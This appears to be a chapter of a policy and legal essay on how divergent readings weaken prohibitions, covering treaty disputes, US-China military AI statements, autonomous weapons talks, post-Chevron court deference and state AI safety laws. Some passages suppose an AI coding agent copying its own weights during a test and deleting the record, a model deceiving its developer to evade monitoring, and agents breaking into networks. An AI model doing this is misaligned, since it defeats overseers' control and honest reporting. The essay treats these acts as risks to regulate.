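In the *Air Services* award that December, the arbitrators accepted the American reading. They approved of the planned retaliation because "each State establishes for itself its legal situation vis-à-vis other States" and the order was not clearly disproportionate. Lawyers call such retaliation a countermeasure, an otherwise unlawful act taken to make another state comply. Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, a countermeasure must be proportionate and, as far as possible, reversible, and it may not involve force. A state that takes countermeasures bears the risk of having misjudged the law. If the United States had stopped the flights and the arbitrators had sided with France, the United States would have been in breach. The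 arbitrators warned that retaliation can escalate, and that it should be "a wager on the wisdom, not on the weakness of the other Party".

Article 60 of the Vienna Convention permits a more drastic response to a material breach, which includes violating a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. A state specially affected by the breach may suspend the treaty between itself and the violator. Any other party may suspend its own obligations if the breach radically changes every party's position, a rule that suits disarmament treaties. A state that wants to suspend must normally give three months' notice, and if the accused state objects, the two states must seek a peaceful settlement.

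Suspending a ban is a poor remedy for a breach when the banned technology is dangerous. Suppose the United States and China had both joined the ban on self-replicating AI, and American officials cleared the coding agent because its customers had signed a consent form. If the Chinese government followed the safety institute's reading, it could call the clearance a material breach and suspend the ban. China would then be free to build self-replicating systems too.

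Something similar happened to the 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. In February 2019 the United States suspended it over a Russian cruise missile. Russia replied that the missile's range was under 500 kilometres and that American launchers in Romania broke the treaty. The treaty ended six months later, leaving both countries free to build the missiles it had banned.

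### Whether Article IV includes enrichment

States have read the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty in opposite ways for much longer. The treaty forbids all but five of its parties to acquire nuclear weapons. Article IV protects every party's "inalienable right" to develop "research, production and use of nuclear energy for peaceful purposes", if done "in conformity with" the treaty's bans on spreading and acquiring weapons. The treaty doesn't mention uranium enrichment, which raises the share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need uranium enriched to between 3% and 5%, and bombs need about 90%, but the same centrifuges can produce both.

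Iran and many developing countries read the right to include enrichment. Their best textual argument comes from Article III, which requires inspections wherever a country without nuclear weapons produces "special fissionable material", a category that includes enriched uranium. It would make little sense to require inspections of an activity that the treaty forbade. They can also cite William Foster, the head of the US arms control agency, who told the Senate in July 1968 that enrichment for a peaceful programme would not violate the treaty if inspectors could monitor it. Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and Brazil have all enriched uranium as treaty members without nuclear weapons.

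American governments have often argued that there is no right to enrich uranium. In 2013 the US negotiator Wendy Sherman told senators that Article IV "does not speak about the right of enrichment at all". On this reading, a right to nuclear energy does not include every way of making fuel, since a country can buy fuel abroad. During the negotiations, Spain wanted the treaty to refer to the entire technology of reactors and fuels, but the drafters did not accept this. The right also depends on compliance. Inspectors found in 2003 that Iran had concealed enrichment work for years, so even a government that accepted a general right to enrich could argue that Iran had temporarily forfeited it.

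The broad reading is stronger on whether the treaty permits enrichment, and the practice of Germany and Japan is hard to explain otherwise. But permission is weaker than entitlement, because a country may be free to enrich uranium without anyone having a duty to sell it centrifuges. It may also trade that freedom away, as the United Arab Emirates did in 2009 in return for nuclear cooperation with the United States.

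### Agreements that avoided the question

The treaty's members hold a review conference every five years and make decisions there by consensus. In 2010 they agreed to respect each country's decisions on peaceful nuclear energy and its "fuel-cycle policies". Supporters and opponents of enrichment both accepted this wording and kept their own readings. Supporters could cite it as an agreed interpretation, while opponents could answer that respecting a policy doesn't mean recognising a right.

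In 2006 the UN Security Council ordered Iran to suspend enrichment. It used its power to impose obligations that prevail over other treaties, so it did not need to decide what Article IV meant. Iran called the order unlawful and continued enriching.

Negotiators did better when they bargained over quantities. In November 2013 Iran and six powers reached an interim agreement. Secretary of State John Kerry said that it did not recognise a right to enrich uranium, while President Hassan Rouhani told Iranians that it did. The full agreement of July 2015 let Iran enrich uranium, but for 15 years it capped enrichment at 3.67% and the stockpile at 300 kilograms. It referred to Iran's right to peaceful nuclear energy "under the relevant articles" of the treaty without listing what the right included, and its terms were not to set a precedent for other countries. A joint commission handled disputes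 over how to carry out the agreement.

This worked for a time because inspectors could weigh a stockpile without interpreting Article IV. They found that Iran kept to the main limits until after the United States withdrew in May 2018. But neither government had given up its reading, so the dispute returned once the limits lost their force. By June 2025 Iran had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%. American negotiators demanded that it stop all enrichment, and Iranian officials replied that their right to enrich was not negotiable.

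Israel, which has never joined the treaty, attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites nine days later. Both countries attacked Iran again in 2026. The law on disputed readings did not authorise these attacks, because neither a countermeasure nor a suspension permits force. The United States told the Security Council in 2025 that it had acted in collective self-defence. But disagreement over enrichment was a large part of why the talks had failed.

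The powers now also disagree about whether the UN Security Council's orders to Iran are in force. In September 2025, Britain, France and Germany used a procedure in the 2015 nuclear deal to restore the Council's earlier resolutions, including the demand that Iran suspend enrichment. Russia and China maintain that the procedure was invalid and that the resolutions have lapsed.

The review conference that met in New York in April and May 2026 could not choose a reading, because governments on either side could block the other's. That September, the White House reported that Trump and Xi had agreed that Iran must never acquire a nuclear weapon, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. The reported agreement covered a part of the treaty that nobody disputes and left the question of enrichment open.

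### Tiny nuclear tests

The 1996 nuclear test ban has a similar gap, because it forbids any "nuclear explosion" but doesn't define one. The United States reads it as a zero-yield rule that bans any experiment that sets off a self-sustaining chain reaction, even one that releases less energy than a kilogram of TNT. Russian officials endorsed that reading when their country ratified the treaty in 2000. Some American critics have long suspected that Russia and China privately allow themselves very small explosions, and in 2019 the head of US military intelligence said that Russia was probably not keeping to the zero-yield standard. Russia denied it. Outsiders can't easily check, because the treaty's monitoring network was designed to detect explosions equivalent to about a thousand tonnes of TNT. The treaty is not in force, as the United States and China never ratified it and Russia withdrew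 its ratification in 2023. In October 2025 President Trump cited other countries' testing when he ordered American tests "on an equal basis".

### What vagueness bought and what it cost

Vague wording made the Non-Proliferation Treaty easier to join. West Germany and Japan had ambitious nuclear industries and might have stayed out of a treaty that banned enrichment. Their membership was a large gain, because a more precise treaty without them would have done less to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Vague wording also let American and Iranian leaders accept the same nuclear agreement in 2015 and defend it at home with incompatible explanations.

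The consequences appeared decades later. Iran could build centrifuges in the belief, or on the pretext, that it was exercising a right, while its adversaries saw them as preparation for a bomb. No procedure forced either side to accept that it might be wrong.

### What Trump and Xi agreed about military AI

The United States and China may already have begun a dispute of this kind. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, and the next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on television that they had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes several versions. Bessent referred to AI as "SI", short for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for it. He first said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI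 makes", and in the same sentence that SI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". Later he said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

The Chinese account mentions no such agreement. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says that the two countries should communicate and coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The report doesn't refer to military decisions. Trump gave a third account. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that he told NBC both leaders favoured at least minimal guardrails for AI but had not defined them.

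Bessent's versions can be reconciled if a person must be involved somehow in every military decision and must approve the major ones. But his last version requires human involvement only at the launch, which would leave software free to make decisions afterwards. The table applies the different wordings to five imaginary cases.

| Case | "Any military decisions" | "Major" actions or operations | AI "under human control" |
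|---|---|---|---|
| Software reroutes a fuel convoy without asking anyone | Forbidden | Allowed | Probably allowed if someone can override it |
| A warship's gun fires automatically at an incoming missile | Forbidden | Allowed | Probably allowed if the crew can switch it off |
| An officer launches a drone, which then picks its own target | Depends on whether the launch counts as involvement | Probably allowed | Unclear |
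| A general approves an offensive, and software picks 2,000 targets that nobody checks | Forbidden if each target is a decision | Allowed if approving the offensive is enough | Unclear |
| Software launches a nuclear missile by itself | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The second row makes it unlikely that either government meant "any" literally. Both navies already have guns that can fire automatically, because a sailor who had to approve each burst would often be too late. The fourth row is the most worrying, because an army could let software choose thousands of people to attack and still truthfully say that a human had launched the operation.

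An oral agreement can bind a state. In 1933 the World Court's predecessor held Norway to a promise about Greenland that its foreign minister had made in conversation with a Danish diplomat. But the minister had written down what he said. Without a shared text from Shenzhen, each government can deny any version but its own. Nine days after the meeting, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) still reported in its headline that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

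The two countries have agreed on a text before. In November 2024, after Xi met President Joe Biden in Lima, both governments reported that the leaders had affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That commitment is narrow, but it specifies the decision it covers, and the two governments' accounts match.

### "Super intelligence" and "AI"

Two months before Shenzhen, the governments had described another agreement in different terms. After Xi's state visit to Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a communication channel for "SI incidents", while the Chinese State Council announced an "AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents". ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts. The White House also said that the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence",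 according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Neither the Chinese text nor Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) uses the term.

If "super intelligence" is only Trump's name for AI, the texts mean the same thing. But researchers usually use the term for systems that far surpass people at almost everything, and a later American government could go back to that meaning. Suppose an AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital's network, much as an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal in June. Chinese officials would call this an AI incident and expect a warning. An American official who read "super intelligence" in the researchers' sense could say that a fairly capable hacking tool didn't qualify.

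Target-recognition software falls into the same gap. A program that only picks out tanks in drone footage is AI, and its output may determine who lives or dies, but it is far from superintelligent. Any ban that used the American term would need to cover such programs explicitly.

### The autonomous weapons talks

Other governments were arguing about human control in Geneva that same week. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties, has hosted talks on autonomous weapons for more than a decade. Its parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

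More than 100 states wanted new law, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding treaty within a year. Russia blocked formal negotiations. Stanciuc's *You cannot hold a machine accountable* (2026) reports that the United States wanted five more years of talks on optional guidelines, and that diplomats told Politico that Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also resisted binding rules. France suggested a document with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany suggested an "international instrument".

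*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), written for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, describes how the mandate was weakened. By Thursday, "consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate". At about two on Saturday morning, the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to both phrases, and by half past three both had been removed. The parties agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that this work will last until 2028. Supporters and opponents of a treaty can both claim that "elaborate" leaves their option open.

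The possible rules had already become weaker in September, when government experts finished drafting them. The United States and Russia got negotiators to drop a requirement that people review targets chosen by AI, according to a *Washington Post* investigation summarised in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). 谭's *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026), a Chinese report on the same investigation, adds that the deleted passages required systems to work predictably and reliably. The two delegations each brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the edits.

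Eleven weeks before Bessent spoke, American diplomats had removed a rule requiring people to be involved in choosing targets. This is the best available evidence of what the American government means by human involvement. If people had to be involved in "any" military decision, they would have to be involved in choosing targets, so the removal fits the "major operations" reading much better.

China's position is also narrower than "human control" suggests. Its 2022 working paper for the talks listed the characteristics of an unacceptable autonomous weapon, including the absence of human control throughout the task and no way to stop the weapon once it has started. A drone with a working off switch would probably not fit that description, even if nobody reviewed its targets. So the American and Chinese governments could each endorse human control in public while allowing much the same weapons,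 which would avoid a dispute between them but leave everyone else with a weak rule.

### Fixing the words

The easiest remedy is a shared written statement. A 1972 arms agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union shows why one is needed. It barred both countries from converting launchers for light missiles into launchers for heavy ones, but they couldn't agree on a definition of "heavy". The United States issued its own, which counted any missile significantly larger than the biggest existing light one. The Soviet Union then deployed the SS-19, which was much larger, and American officials had to concede that this broke no agreed rule. Bessent's description of Shenzhen has about the same standing as that American definition.

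An agreed statement on military AI should name the decisions it covers and specify what the human has to do. It might require a named officer to approve each target before software attacks a person, with an exception for defence against incoming missiles. The English and Chinese versions should have equal authority and use the same term for AI. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. They may well be unable to agree on a rule for approving targets, but they could at least put the 2024 nuclear commitment into a joint text and state that it covers every kind of AI.

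### A commission for private complaints

A standing commission can handle cases that a statement does not cover. The United States and the Soviet Union set up the Standing Consultative Commission in 1972 to privately discuss compliance with their missile agreements. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty forbade testing air-defence equipment "in an ABM mode", meaning against long-range missiles. American officials complained that the Soviet Union had run an air-defence radar during missile tests. The activity stopped soon afterwards, and in 1978 the commission produced an agreed statement of what the phrase covered.

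The commission could not make a government give up a prohibited installation it was determined to keep. In 1983 American satellites found a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk, where the treaty allowed no early-warning radar. Soviet officials insisted for years that it was for tracking objects in space. The Soviet foreign minister admitted in 1989 that the radar violated the treaty, after Soviet leaders had decided that good relations mattered more than keeping it.

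An AI commission would have more trouble getting evidence. A satellite can photograph a radar the size of a stadium, but a drone looks the same whether or not an officer approved its target. The parties would have to keep tamper-resistant records of approvals and agree on when to share them, which armed forces will dislike. The commission could still be useful without those records, because its members could compare how they classify a ship's gun or a drone swarm and discover disagreements before they lead to deaths.

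### Making the incident channel usable

Rival states can use a communication channel without agreeing on what a red line means or whether it has been crossed. If an American AI agent attacked a Chinese power grid by mistake, a quick call could stop the Chinese government from treating the failure as an act of war. After the September summit, both governments also promised to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

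Berkowitz noted that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the AI channel or what each side would have to report. A 1971 agreement offers a model. It required the United States and the Soviet Union to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that could lead to a nuclear detonation. An AI version could list events that officials can recognise without interpretation, such as an agent operating on the other country's networks without permission, a model copying itself beyond its developer's control, or a weapon firing without the approval its army requires.

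A call between rival states also helps only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary. Routine test calls and working contacts between technical staff on both sides would make unanswered calls less likely, but a government that wants to show its anger could still refuse to answer.

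## Who decides what a US AI prohibition means after Chevron

Unlike the United States and China, American agencies and judges have a common court, the US Supreme Court. It can settle what any federal law means, and every other US court must follow it. But it hears only about 60 cases a year, so most disputes about meaning end before reaching it. For forty years, the reading chosen by the agency in charge of the law usually prevailed. Since 2024, judges have had to choose the reading themselves, so a federal AI prohibition could mean one thing in Texas and another in California for years.

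### How an agency could set one national meaning

Chevron deference takes its name from a 1984 case about the Clean Air Act, which required permits for major new "stationary sources" of pollution. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) let states treat a whole factory as one source. A company could then add a polluting unit without the usual permit if it cut emissions elsewhere on the site. An environmental group argued that each unit was a source.

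The Supreme Court sided with the EPA and set out two steps for such cases. A court first had to ask whether Congress had directly addressed the question. If it had, Congress's answer governed. If the law was silent or ambiguous, the court had to accept any permissible reading by the agency, even if the judges would have preferred another.

Chevron kept the law uniform. Each of the twelve regional appeals courts sets precedent only for its own part of the country, but under Chevron all twelve could disagree about the best reading of a law and still uphold the agency's. The agency could also change its reading later. In 2005 the Supreme Court let agencies replace a reading that an appeals court had already adopted, unless that court had found the law unambiguous.

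### Loper Bright and McLaughlin

The U.S. Supreme Court case *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) began when fishing companies challenged a rule that made them pay for the observers they had to carry on their boats. Two appeals courts had upheld the rule under Chevron, but six justices voted to overrule Chevron. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires reviewing courts to decide "all relevant questions of law", and the justices concluded that courts must therefore find the best reading of a statute themselves.

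Under *Skidmore v. Swift* (1944), an agency's view may still persuade a judge. Its weight depends on how thorough, well reasoned and consistent the agency has been. The International Court of Justice weighs the readings of expert committees in much the same way. Congress may also give an agency the power to define a term, and a court then checks only that the agency stayed within its authority and reasoned sensibly. As an example, the Supreme Court cited a nuclear safety law that requires companies to report defects that could create a "substantial safety hazard", a term the Nuclear Regulatory Commission defines in regulations.

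A year later, the justices made agencies' interpretations of statutes easier to contest. McLaughlin, a chiropractic practice, had sued the healthcare company McKesson over faxed advertisements. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) then issued an order that excluded online fax services from the law on junk faxes. The trial judge treated the order as binding, which left McLaughlin with claims over 12 faxes and $6,000 in damages, according to the Constitutional Law Reporter (2025).

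The Hobbs Act lets people challenge such orders only in appeals courts and within 60 days, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Leveling—or Blowing Up—the Hobbs Act Playing Field?* (2025) explains. But the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for McLaughlin. It held that trial courts in civil enforcement cases must interpret the law for themselves, while giving the agency appropriate respect, according to SCOTUSblog's *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates, Inc. v. McKesson Corporation*.

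A company that dislikes an agency's reading can therefore wait until somebody sues it, then contest the reading in any of 94 federal trial districts. If appeals courts disagree, the split lasts until the Supreme Court takes a case. In the dispute over the child taken from Chile, the split lasted a decade.

### How often agencies lose

*Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts* (Goodwin and Holm, 2026) examined 91 cases from the first 14 months after Loper Bright. Agencies' readings prevailed in 57% of them, compared with 77% in a 2017 study of cases decided under Chevron.

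| How the court decided | Cases | Agency's reading prevailed |
|---|---|---|
| An earlier ruling had settled the meaning | 5 | 5 (100%) |
| The law was unambiguous | 19 | 4 (21%) |
| Congress had given the agency discretion | 18 | 16 (89%) |
| The judges chose the best reading themselves | 49 | 27 (55%) |
| All | 91 | 52 (57%) |

Delegation probably helps agencies, but the third row may overstate how much, because a judge who finds that Congress gave an agency discretion has already decided much of the case in its favour. *Skidmore* made little visible difference. Agencies won 8 of the 15 cases in which judges considered its factors, about the same rate as in the rest of that group.

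In *Deference Realities*, Stiglitz (2026) doubts that the formal rule matters much. The study of about 500,000 published federal cases since 1875 found no consistent link between how much deference the law required and how often agencies won. Overworked judges may defer to agencies whatever the rule, and judges who care about a case can usually find a way around the rule. Win rates can also hide a real effect, because agencies may try bolder readings when they expect deference. The study stops before Loper Bright, but early signs also suggest that the formal rule has limited effect. In *Courts Back Agencies Despite Loper Bright Ruling, DOJ Says*, Lucero (2026) reports a Justice Department lawyer's view that appeals courts had still mostly upheld agencies' readings of ambiguous laws.

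None of these figures measures how often courts disagree about the same law. Agencies could win 57% of their cases whether the courts agreed about every law or were divided over most of them. A count of the laws that appeals courts interpret differently would be a better guide to what an AI developer will face.

### Changing with each president

Critics of Chevron objected that it let a law's meaning change with each administration. They often cite net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike. Whether the FCC can require it depends on whether broadband is an "information service" or a "telecommunications service". The agency chose "information service" under George W. Bush, then switched under Barack Obama, again under Donald Trump and again under Joe Biden. In January 2025 an appeals court applied Loper Bright and rejected the Biden administration's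 reading.

Such reversals seem to have been rare. *Regulatory Settlement, Stare Decisis, and Loper Bright* (Bressman and Stack, 2025) found 96 decisions between 2004 and 2024 in which the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld an agency's reading of an ambiguous law. Agencies later reversed only three of the rules involved. The study leaves out informal guidance and rules that no court had reviewed, but it suggests that net neutrality was an exception. An AI prohibition could well be another exception if the two parties disagree about it as sharply.

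Chevron's defenders valued uniformity and expertise, arguing that an agency that employs engineers is better placed than a judge to say when software is "capable" of something. The justices replied that judges can learn from an agency's experience without having to obey it, and that Congress doesn't necessarily prefer a uniform reading to a correct one. Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *De Novo Review Is Working* (2026) adds that Chevron encouraged agencies to exceed their powers, so a lower win rate for agencies may be a healthy correction.

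For a red line, uniformity deserves more weight than the justices gave it, because challengers could take most of their cases against a ban to a single lenient appeals court.

### The Take It Down Act

The Take It Down Act, which Trump signed in May 2025, is the closest thing to a federal AI red line. It criminalizes publishing intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including realistic AI-generated ones. Since May 2026 it has also required online platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The law applies to the people who publish the images and the platforms that host them, while the EU's ban on similar images applies to the AI systems that produce them.

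The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the removal duty. It sent warning letters to a dozen websites in May 2026. The FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) asks victims to report platforms that miss the deadline.

The duty covers services that primarily provide a forum for content from their users. A social network clearly qualifies. But suppose an AI image generator has a public gallery where a tenth of its customers post their pictures. The FTC might call the gallery a forum, while the company might answer that its main business is making images. Congress did not expressly give the FTC power to define a covered platform, so a court in California could accept the agency's view while a court in Texas rejects it. Under Chevron, a formal rule could have bound judges, though informal guidance rarely did.

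Platforms must also make "reasonable efforts" to remove identical copies. In Loper Bright, the Supreme Court listed "reasonable" among the words that can leave an agency flexibility, but it was discussing laws that direct an agency to regulate. This requirement governs platforms directly, so the FTC would have an argument for deference, but not a strong one.

The Justice Department prosecutes the people who publish the images. Judges do not have to defer to prosecutors on how a crime is defined, so a criminal court may develop its own view of which images count as intimate.

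### Export controls and the Pentagon

Courts review some federal decisions much less closely. Loper Bright rests on the Administrative Procedure Act, and in 2018 Congress exempted export controls from the act's judicial review provisions. If the Commerce Department decides that its controls cover a particular AI chip, an exporter can usually argue only that the department exceeded its powers altogether or violated the Constitution. The department is therefore close to being a lead interpreter, though a new administration can change the department's reading.

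The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, shows that national security also makes judges cautious. Anthropic's terms ruled out fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) mentions that the two sides also argued over whether the existing prohibitions barred the use of Claude in a military operation then under way abroad.

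In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes, and the company challenged each designation in a different court. The Northern District of California (2026) ruled for Anthropic in August, and the D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon in September by two votes to one.

| | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
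| Who might cause the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Designation | Unlawful | Lawful |
| Pentagon's motive | Mainly Anthropic's criticism of the government | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |

The courts were interpreting different statutes, one that refers to a person and one that refers to an adversary. An American supplier that openly refuses a contract term is certainly a person, but it is harder to call it an adversary. If the judges had swapped statutes, their conclusions on this point would have swapped too. They would still have disagreed about motive, because that disagreement concerns what the Pentagon did and why. Even on motive, however, each court was reviewing a separate designation.

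Deference to the government did not guarantee the outcome. The California judge accepted that the government deserves deference on national security, but found that the government's own words and actions showed another purpose. The D.C. Circuit had been more reluctant to intervene from the start. In April, it weighed a company's financial loss against "judicial management" of how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

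The Pentagon still treated Anthropic as a risk after losing in California, because the other designation remained. CCIA, a technology trade association, complains in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the later ruling widened the meaning of supply-chain risk and left contractors less certain of their position. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case in October. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), Morse expects the court to agree.

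### Three state laws and three final courts

The Supreme Court makes the final decision on what federal law means. But states have written most of the American rules on catastrophic AI risk, and each state's highest court is the final interpreter of that state's law.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers risks that an advanced model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve certain conduct, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or evading the developer's control. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, originally set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, but legislators amended it to follow California's definitions closely. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York.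 A similar Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits, which begin in 2028.

Here too, officials in different states could read identical wording differently. In California, a critical safety incident can include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to elicit it doesn't count. Suppose the coding agent copied its weights during a test of its programming skills, then deleted the record of it. One state's officials could demand a report because the test wasn't designed to elicit deception, while another's could accept the company's argument that it had invited deception by switching off the safeguards.

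How state judges treat officials' readings also varies by state. California courts use their own judgment and weigh an agency's view according to the circumstances, much as in *Skidmore*. New York courts generally defer when a question calls for technical expertise, but not when it only requires reading the statute. Illinois courts have traditionally given substantial weight to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law, which is closer to *Chevron*. If the three states' highest courts read the same sentence differently, the US Supreme Court could not choose between their readings.

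Federal judges sometimes apply state law as well. They can often ask the state's highest court what that law means, a procedure similar to the EU's preliminary reference. That might be useful in Minnesota, where xAI has sued to block a state ban on "nudification" technology. The technology writer Mike Masnick argues that the ban is so broad that it violates the right to free speech. A federal court can block the law if he is right, but only Minnesota's courts can authoritatively interpret it more narrowly.

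Congress could pre-empt the state laws by replacing them with a single federal one. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and told the FTC and FCC to examine whether federal rules could override some of them. An executive order cannot displace a state statute by itself, but a federal agency's rule can, only if Congress gave the agency that power. After Loper Bright, judges decide independently whether Congress did. In late 2026 California's law was still in force, and New York had opened registration for the developers its law will cover.

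### Writing a lead interpreter into the law

Congress can restore much of what Chevron provided, one prohibition at a time. If it enacted the ban on self-replicating AI, it could add this clause:

> A system is "capable" of replicating itself if it does so under test conditions that the Commission defines by regulation. Anyone may challenge the regulation in the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of its publication. No court may review the regulation in any later proceeding.

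The first sentence follows the nuclear safety law and makes the agency the lead interpreter. The other two make a single appeals court the only court below the Supreme Court that can review the agency's work. Congress did something similar in the supply-chain statute that the D.C. Circuit applied to Anthropic. That statute sends every challenge to the D.C. Circuit and bars review elsewhere. After McLaughlin, Congress has to state the bar on later review explicitly. According to a Federalist Society case summary, some statutes expressly preclude later challenges, but the Hobbs Act doesn't.

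The bar would be hard on a company founded after the 60 days had passed, and a court might find it unconstitutional in a criminal case. Congress could reduce the problem by letting newcomers ask the agency to revise its regulation and appeal to the same court if the agency refused.

A new administration could still weaken the test conditions. Congress could prevent this by writing a minimum into the statute, such as a requirement to test with safeguards off, and allowing the agency only to add to it. Without pre-emption, the federal definition would not control state laws, but states could adopt it by reference. If a state automatically adopted later federal changes, it would also adopt any weakening that Congress had left the agency free to make.

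## Whether disagreement weakens a prohibition meant to prevent catastrophe

Differing interpretations of a ban are dangerous when one body's permission can put everyone at risk, because the most permissive body then decides for the rest, but they can coexist safely if each affects only the people in one country.

When any one of several people can take an action that affects them all, somebody is likely to take it by mistake, even if everyone means well. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) calls this the unilateralist's curse and illustrates it with Thomas Austin, an Australian landowner who in 1859 imported a dozen or two rabbits to hunt. Many other people could have done the same. The rabbits spread rapidly and destroyed large areas of farmland.

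### The unilateralist's curse

In their model, each actor wants to go ahead only if the action would do more good than harm. Nobody knows the action's true value, so each actor relies on an estimate with a random error. If p is the chance that one actor mistakes a harmful action for a beneficial one, the chance that at least one of N actors does so is 1 − (1 − p)^N. For an action whose net harm equals one standard deviation of the errors, p is about 16%. The chance that at least one actor makes this mistake is then about 50% with four actors and 82% with ten.

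Larger groups usually make better estimates on average, but their highest estimate also tends to be further above the true value. Under the unilateralist's curse, that highest estimate determines the outcome.

The reverse happens when any one actor can block an action. The outcome then depends on the lowest estimate of the action's value, and the group rejects too many good proposals. Bostrom and colleagues cite UN Security Council vetoes as an example.

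Obeying national law doesn't solve the problem, because the country with the most favourable view of an action is the most likely to allow it. Good intentions don't solve it either, as *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out about frontier AI companies.

*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* objects to treating the curse as a flaw of all agents, because actors who understand it can correct for it by demanding stronger evidence before they act alone. A regulator that knew nine others had refused the coding agent should ask what they had seen that it had missed. But asking only helps if the regulator hears about the refusals and its permissiveness is a mistake rather than a deliberate choice.

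### Ten regulators and one threshold

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose AI systems become dangerous above a score of 100 on some test, and ten regulators each estimate that threshold. Their errors are independent, unbiased and normally distributed, with a standard deviation s of 10 points.

| Whose estimate governs | Error in the effective limit | Effective limit in the example |
|---|---|---|
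| The most permissive, because the developer chooses its regulator | About 1.54s too high on average | About 115 |
| The strictest, because the developer must satisfy all ten | About 1.54s too low on average | About 85 |
| A single regulator's | Right on average, with a typical error of s | Usually 90 to 110 |
| The median of the ten | Right on average, with a typical error of about 0.37s | Usually 96 to 104 |

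With the same ten honest regulators, the limit is 115 if the developer needs only one approval and 85 if it needs all ten.

Shared errors change these results. If half the variance comes from something that misleads all ten regulators, such as a flawed benchmark, the developer that chooses its regulator gains only 1.09s. But the median's typical error doubles to 0.75s, because voting can't correct an error that all ten regulators share.

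Letting developers choose is worse under political pressure. If one government raises its estimate by 2s to help a local company, the most permissive limit is on average 2.25s too high. The median moves by no more than 0.14s, however much that government raises its estimate. The median would offer little protection if six of the ten governments raised their estimates in the same way.

Having fewer regulators helps only partly. With three, the most permissive estimate is still 0.85s too high on average, and the median's typical error rises to 0.67s. With 27, the number of EU member states, the most permissive estimate is about 2s too high.

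### How far real thresholds differ

Real thresholds can be much further apart than these. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at "hundreds of billions of dollars", compared with $1 billion in California's SB 53. Companies' safety frameworks also rarely set explicit numerical limits on risk, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

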